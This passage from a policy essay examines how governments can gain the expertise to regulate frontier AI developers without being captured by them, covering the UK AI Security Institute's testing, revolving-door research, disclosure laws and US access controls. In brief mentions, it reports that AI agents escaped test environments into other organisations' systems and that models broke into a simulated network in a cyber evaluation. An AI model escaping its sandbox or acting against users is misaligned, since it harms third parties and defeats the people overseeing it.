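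Some evidence points away from capture. In June 2026 investors and executives were complaining that the US government made ad hoc decisions about access to frontier AI instead of setting clear rules. Mark Pincus, who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said it was "hard to build when there's a moving target", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). An industry that had captured its regulator would presumably have got a policy it liked better, although ad hoc decisions could still favour one company over another.

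### When different causes produce the same rule

Even if a rule clearly suits developers, its content may not show why officials adopted it. Social scientists call this observational equivalence. Several explanations predict the same observation, so researchers cannot use that observation to choose between them.

Suppose a government requires each frontier developer to write and follow its own safety framework, but sets no limits itself. Honest officials might have chosen this because they couldn't tell what a stricter rule would do. Corrupt officials might have known of a stricter rule that would work, but kept quiet in the hope of a job with a developer. Or the developers might have been right to argue that fixed limits would soon go out of date, as the old thresholds did when reasoning models arrived. The text of the rule and the record of meetings between officials and companies could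 be identical in all three cases.

Internal documents showing what officials knew at the time would help distinguish the explanations. So would seeing what happens after the agency hires independent experts. If honest ignorance explains the rule, officials should tighten it once the experts can tell them what a stricter one would do. If the developers' argument was sound, the experts should advise leaving the rule alone. If officials colluded, they already know that a stricter rule would work, so hiring experts would change little unless the experts exposed them. Limiting officials' later jobs with developers would probably do more.

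## Can governments build enough expertise of their own?

McCarty's remedy, as Moss and Carpenter report it, is for agencies in complex fields to develop "career paths and educational opportunities" for key staff that are more independent of the industry. With such staff, an agency could reject a firm's preferred policy without having to guess at the alternative, which would reduce the expertise rent.

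A chapter by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar in the same book gives this some support. Cuéllar asked why the Department of Agriculture, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had achieved some independence from the industries they regulate, while the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives had much less from gun dealers. The more independent agencies had built up their own scientific expertise. But a comparison of four agencies cannot show whether the expertise or the independence came first. Strong political backing might also help an agency both to hire scientists and to stand up to an industry.

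Outside experts may not be independent either. Luigi Zingales asks in another chapter whether special interests have captured academic economists. If they have, an honest agency that consulted professors could still adopt the industry's view. AI researchers who hope for data, funding or jobs from developers may pose the same problem.

### What a public testing body can find out

The UK set up its AI Security Institute in November 2023. According to its parent department's annual report (DSIT, 2026), the institute has more than 100 technical staff, has tested over 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with bringing top technical talent into government even though it pays less than private companies. The institute lists senior alumni of OpenAI and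 Google DeepMind among its staff, so not all of them have had careers independent of the industry.

In December 2026 the institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months designing, building and securing. Its earlier networks had contained a deliberate weakness for models to find, but this one did not. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The results gave the government its own evidence to support OpenAI's rating of the two newer models as "Critical" for cyber capability.

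The institute still needed OpenAI's help to test GPT-6.2 Astra before release, from 10 to 13 November, with the cyber safeguards switched off. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the results therefore do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on. An outsider who waited for the release and paid for access might have learned only how well the safeguards worked.

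The institute has no legal power to demand this kind of access. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from it until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) described it as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute regained access after 17 days, when the administration dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

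In the earlier worked example, the agency's staff could learn the answer at a fixed cost, whatever the firm did. The British case is different because a developer, or the developer's own government, can make learning much harder by withholding the model. Officials would learn something from a refusal, but not what a stricter rule would do. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reported in October that the government planned to change legislation. A month later Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that the institute still relied on developers' goodwill and that changing this would take legislation.

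Governments also need money to test models well. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports a UK institute's warning that cheap tests can underestimate what a model can do. An agency that could afford only cheap tests might wrongly believe that it had checked a developer's claims. Britain is spending more, but some of the help comes from AI companies. According to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs*, OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new biosecurity laboratory. That adds capacity, but the laboratory could lose some autonomy if it comes to rely on them.

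### Hiring people from the industry

An agency can acquire expertise faster by recruiting people who already have it. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) summarises a study of the heads of 50 US federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. The study traced each person's career since college and found that "revolving-door" regulators were tougher on industry than the rest, contrary to the usual fear that they will go easy on it. Regulators counted as revolving-door if they had worked in the private sector for more than six consecutive months both before and after running the agency.

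Duchin and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, an earlier version, give the size of the differences. Agencies under revolving-door heads took 53 per cent more enforcement actions a year, and the dollar amount was 486 per cent higher. Their score for making rules, which gives more weight to important ones, was 17 per cent higher. These estimates allow for differences between agencies and between years. (The paper puts the sample at roughly 500 people in one place and 1,338 in another. The larger figure would mean about 27 heads per agency in 23 years, which is hard to square with an average tenure of 4.1 years, so it may count people more than once.)

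This is good evidence against the idea that private-sector experience generally makes regulators passive. It is weaker evidence about hiring from the regulated industry, because the study counts a job anywhere in the private sector. The study also cannot rule out that presidents chose such people for agencies they already wanted to be active. Revolving-door heads were also 45 to 60 per cent more likely to oversee rules of above-median complexity, measured by features such as length and the number of logical conditions. Duchin and Wang suggest that regulators may benefit from complicated rules because future employers will pay for help with them. If so, insiders could enforce the law vigorously while also making later officials more dependent on other insiders.

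Hübert, Rezaee and Colner (2021), in *Going Into Government*, make a formal argument for hiring from industry. In their model, everyone values a policy's quality, but government and industry disagree about its ideological position. The industry offers to supply quality in return for a position closer to its own. An insider who joins the government makes quality easier for the government to produce and may make it harder for the industry. The industry then has to offer better terms or give up trying to influence the policy. This can happen even if the insider shares all the industry's views, and she may still want the job because the improvement in quality outweighs her dislike of the policy's position.

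The argument works only if the government also invests in capacity of its own. In one of the paper's illustrations, that investment costs 1/3. The quality the government can then produce is worth, after production costs,

1 / (4(1 − π)),

where π is the proportion by which the insider reduces those costs. Without her, π is zero and the value is 1/4, so the government doesn't invest. If she reduces costs by 80 per cent, the value is 5/4 and it does. The investment pays once she reduces costs by more than a quarter. But if an insider pulls the government's goals towards the industry's instead of adding capacity, the industry gains.

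Hübert and colleagues point to the technology executives whom President Obama hired, some of whom helped repair the government's health insurance website after it crashed in 2013. Their work shows insiders can bring badly needed skills, though repairing a website is different from restraining a former employer. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* reports that regulators from industry favour their former employers, but less so over time. A public testing body could therefore start a recruit from OpenAI on other companies' models.

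Future employers may be a bigger problem than past ones. Duchin and Wang cite research by Tabakovic and Wollmann, who found that US patent examiners granted more patents, and less-cited ones, to firms that later hired them. They also cite two studies of SEC lawyers that seem to conflict. In one, lawyers who went on to private jobs had enforced the law more aggressively. In the other, by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, lawyers filed more enforcement actions after they became subject to stricter limits on their later employment. Both could be right, because ambitious lawyers may do more than their colleagues but less than they would if the firms they investigated could never hire them. The second study is better evidence of how job prospects affect enforcement, since it is based on a change in the rules and not just on differences between people.

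If such moves were banned, some talented people might never join the agency. ProMarket's *Closing the revolving door comes with tradeoffs* (2023) describes this dilemma, and PBS reports a similar warning from a study of the careers of more than 35,000 bank regulators. The problem could be especially serious in AI, where a public body already pays less than the companies that want the same people. Temporarily barring staff from joining a company whose models they have tested would probably deter fewer recruits than a ban on joining any company in the industry.

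### Making developers disclose

Legislatures can also reduce this dependence by requiring firms to hand over information. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) describe the main laws.

| Law | Main requirement or power | Independent check | Start |
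|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers publish safety frameworks, report incidents within 15 days and must respect whistleblower protections | No annual audit | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours | No annual audit | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to California and New York | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Start of 2027 |
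| EU, AI Act | The European Commission can evaluate models and restrict their access to the market | The Commission's own evaluation | Powers since 2 August 2026 |

New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, while the EU can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum EU fine would be €300 million.

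The state laws resemble McCarty's 2017 model, in which the agency learns by watching how the firm regulates itself. Officials can watch a company's published framework, but it may describe a test without giving the results, and the company decides what to promise in it. If a law punishes developers for breaking their own promises, they have a reason to promise less. The EU's powers fit McCarty's model less well because the Commission, which supervises these AI models through its AI Office, can examine one itself. But it is uncertain how far those powers extend. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside the law.

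Publishing information can also help when the agency is weak. Moss and Carpenter describe research by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, who found that mine safety regulators became more aggressive after well-publicised disasters. They also note that Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste in 1980, over the chemical industry's fierce opposition, after news coverage of contamination at Love Canal. Reports of AI incidents could help in the same way if the public can see them. President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October 2026 that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times.

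Outside auditors could do some work that officials cannot, but they need access too. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed them as credible partners but argued that the arrangement fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. One of the four, Apollo Research, later complained that OpenAI had narrowed its four-month pilot. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, this may leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. Illinois's audits will face the same problem if developers can decide what the auditors see.

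McCarty's 2017 model also predicts that a firm will invest less in regulating itself if it expects an agency with different goals to exploit what the firm learns. So far there is little sign of such a decline. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described stronger monitoring and security that would guide the pace of the company's work. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards from training to release.

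Neither document is a fair test of the prediction. In August OpenAI linked its changes to the break-in at Hugging Face and to signs that a coming model might have critical cyber capabilities. Those dangers could have increased its spending on safety even if fear of regulation was holding it back. Most of the laws are also too new to test it. A better test would compare developers just above and just below New York's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, before and after 2027. Even that might show little, because there are few frontier developers and much of their safety spending is private.

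### Rules that need less knowledge

Governments could also choose rules that officials can enforce with less understanding of the industry, as Weber proposed for finance. In the worked example, a ban is better than an ignorant agency if the public would lose little from giving up the activity. The AI counterpart is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

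Under such a ban, officials would not have to judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate. They would still have to decide which systems had the forbidden traits, and developers would know most about that. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the bill would cover existing systems. If so, the public would lose the benefits of those systems as well as any that more advanced ones might bring. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That would restrict less of the technology, but inspectors would need access to companies' research to distinguish the banned work from ordinary help with coding.

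Opponents of regulation can argue that if officials cannot understand an industry and companies will bend whatever rules they write, perhaps the government should leave it alone. Moss and Carpenter reply that this follows only if capture is strong. Even then, a government can replace the regulator instead of deregulating, as France did with its medicines agency after a scandal over the drug Mediator. The argument for deregulation also depends on an unregulated industry doing limited harm, and officials who don't understand AI have little basis for assuming that.

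### One regulator or several?

Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued in 1999 for dividing an industry's oversight among several regulators. Each would have only part of the information, and so less discretion to do the industry favours. But Moss and Carpenter point out that each may also have less expertise.

Agencies that divide the oversight of AI need not each start from nothing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national safety institutes already use Inspect, the UK institute's free software for testing models. Agencies that share tests and results could spread the cost of learning while keeping separate powers, which would preserve the protection against collusion that Laffont and Martimort describe. In the worked example, two agencies that split an inquiry costing 4 would each hold the firm to an outcome of about 1.4, instead of 2. Such cooperation can be fragile,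 as it was in September, when a White House request interrupted another government's access.

### The American testing framework

The US government's dealings with AI developers in 2026 show that a state can exert a lot of control over them, but not that it understands the technology. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July.

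In June the administration also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. The plan involved approving access customer by customer, according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026). *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official denied that the government approves companies' releases. In early November, officials were still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

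The UK institute has technical skill but cannot compel a developer to cooperate. The US government has shown that it can take a model off the market, but not how well it can evaluate one. The Commerce Department has a technical body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but so little has been published that outsiders cannot tell what part its tests played in the government's decisions. If officials relied mainly on Anthropic's own evidence when they let its models return, the company kept much of its advantage over them even while its products were off the market.
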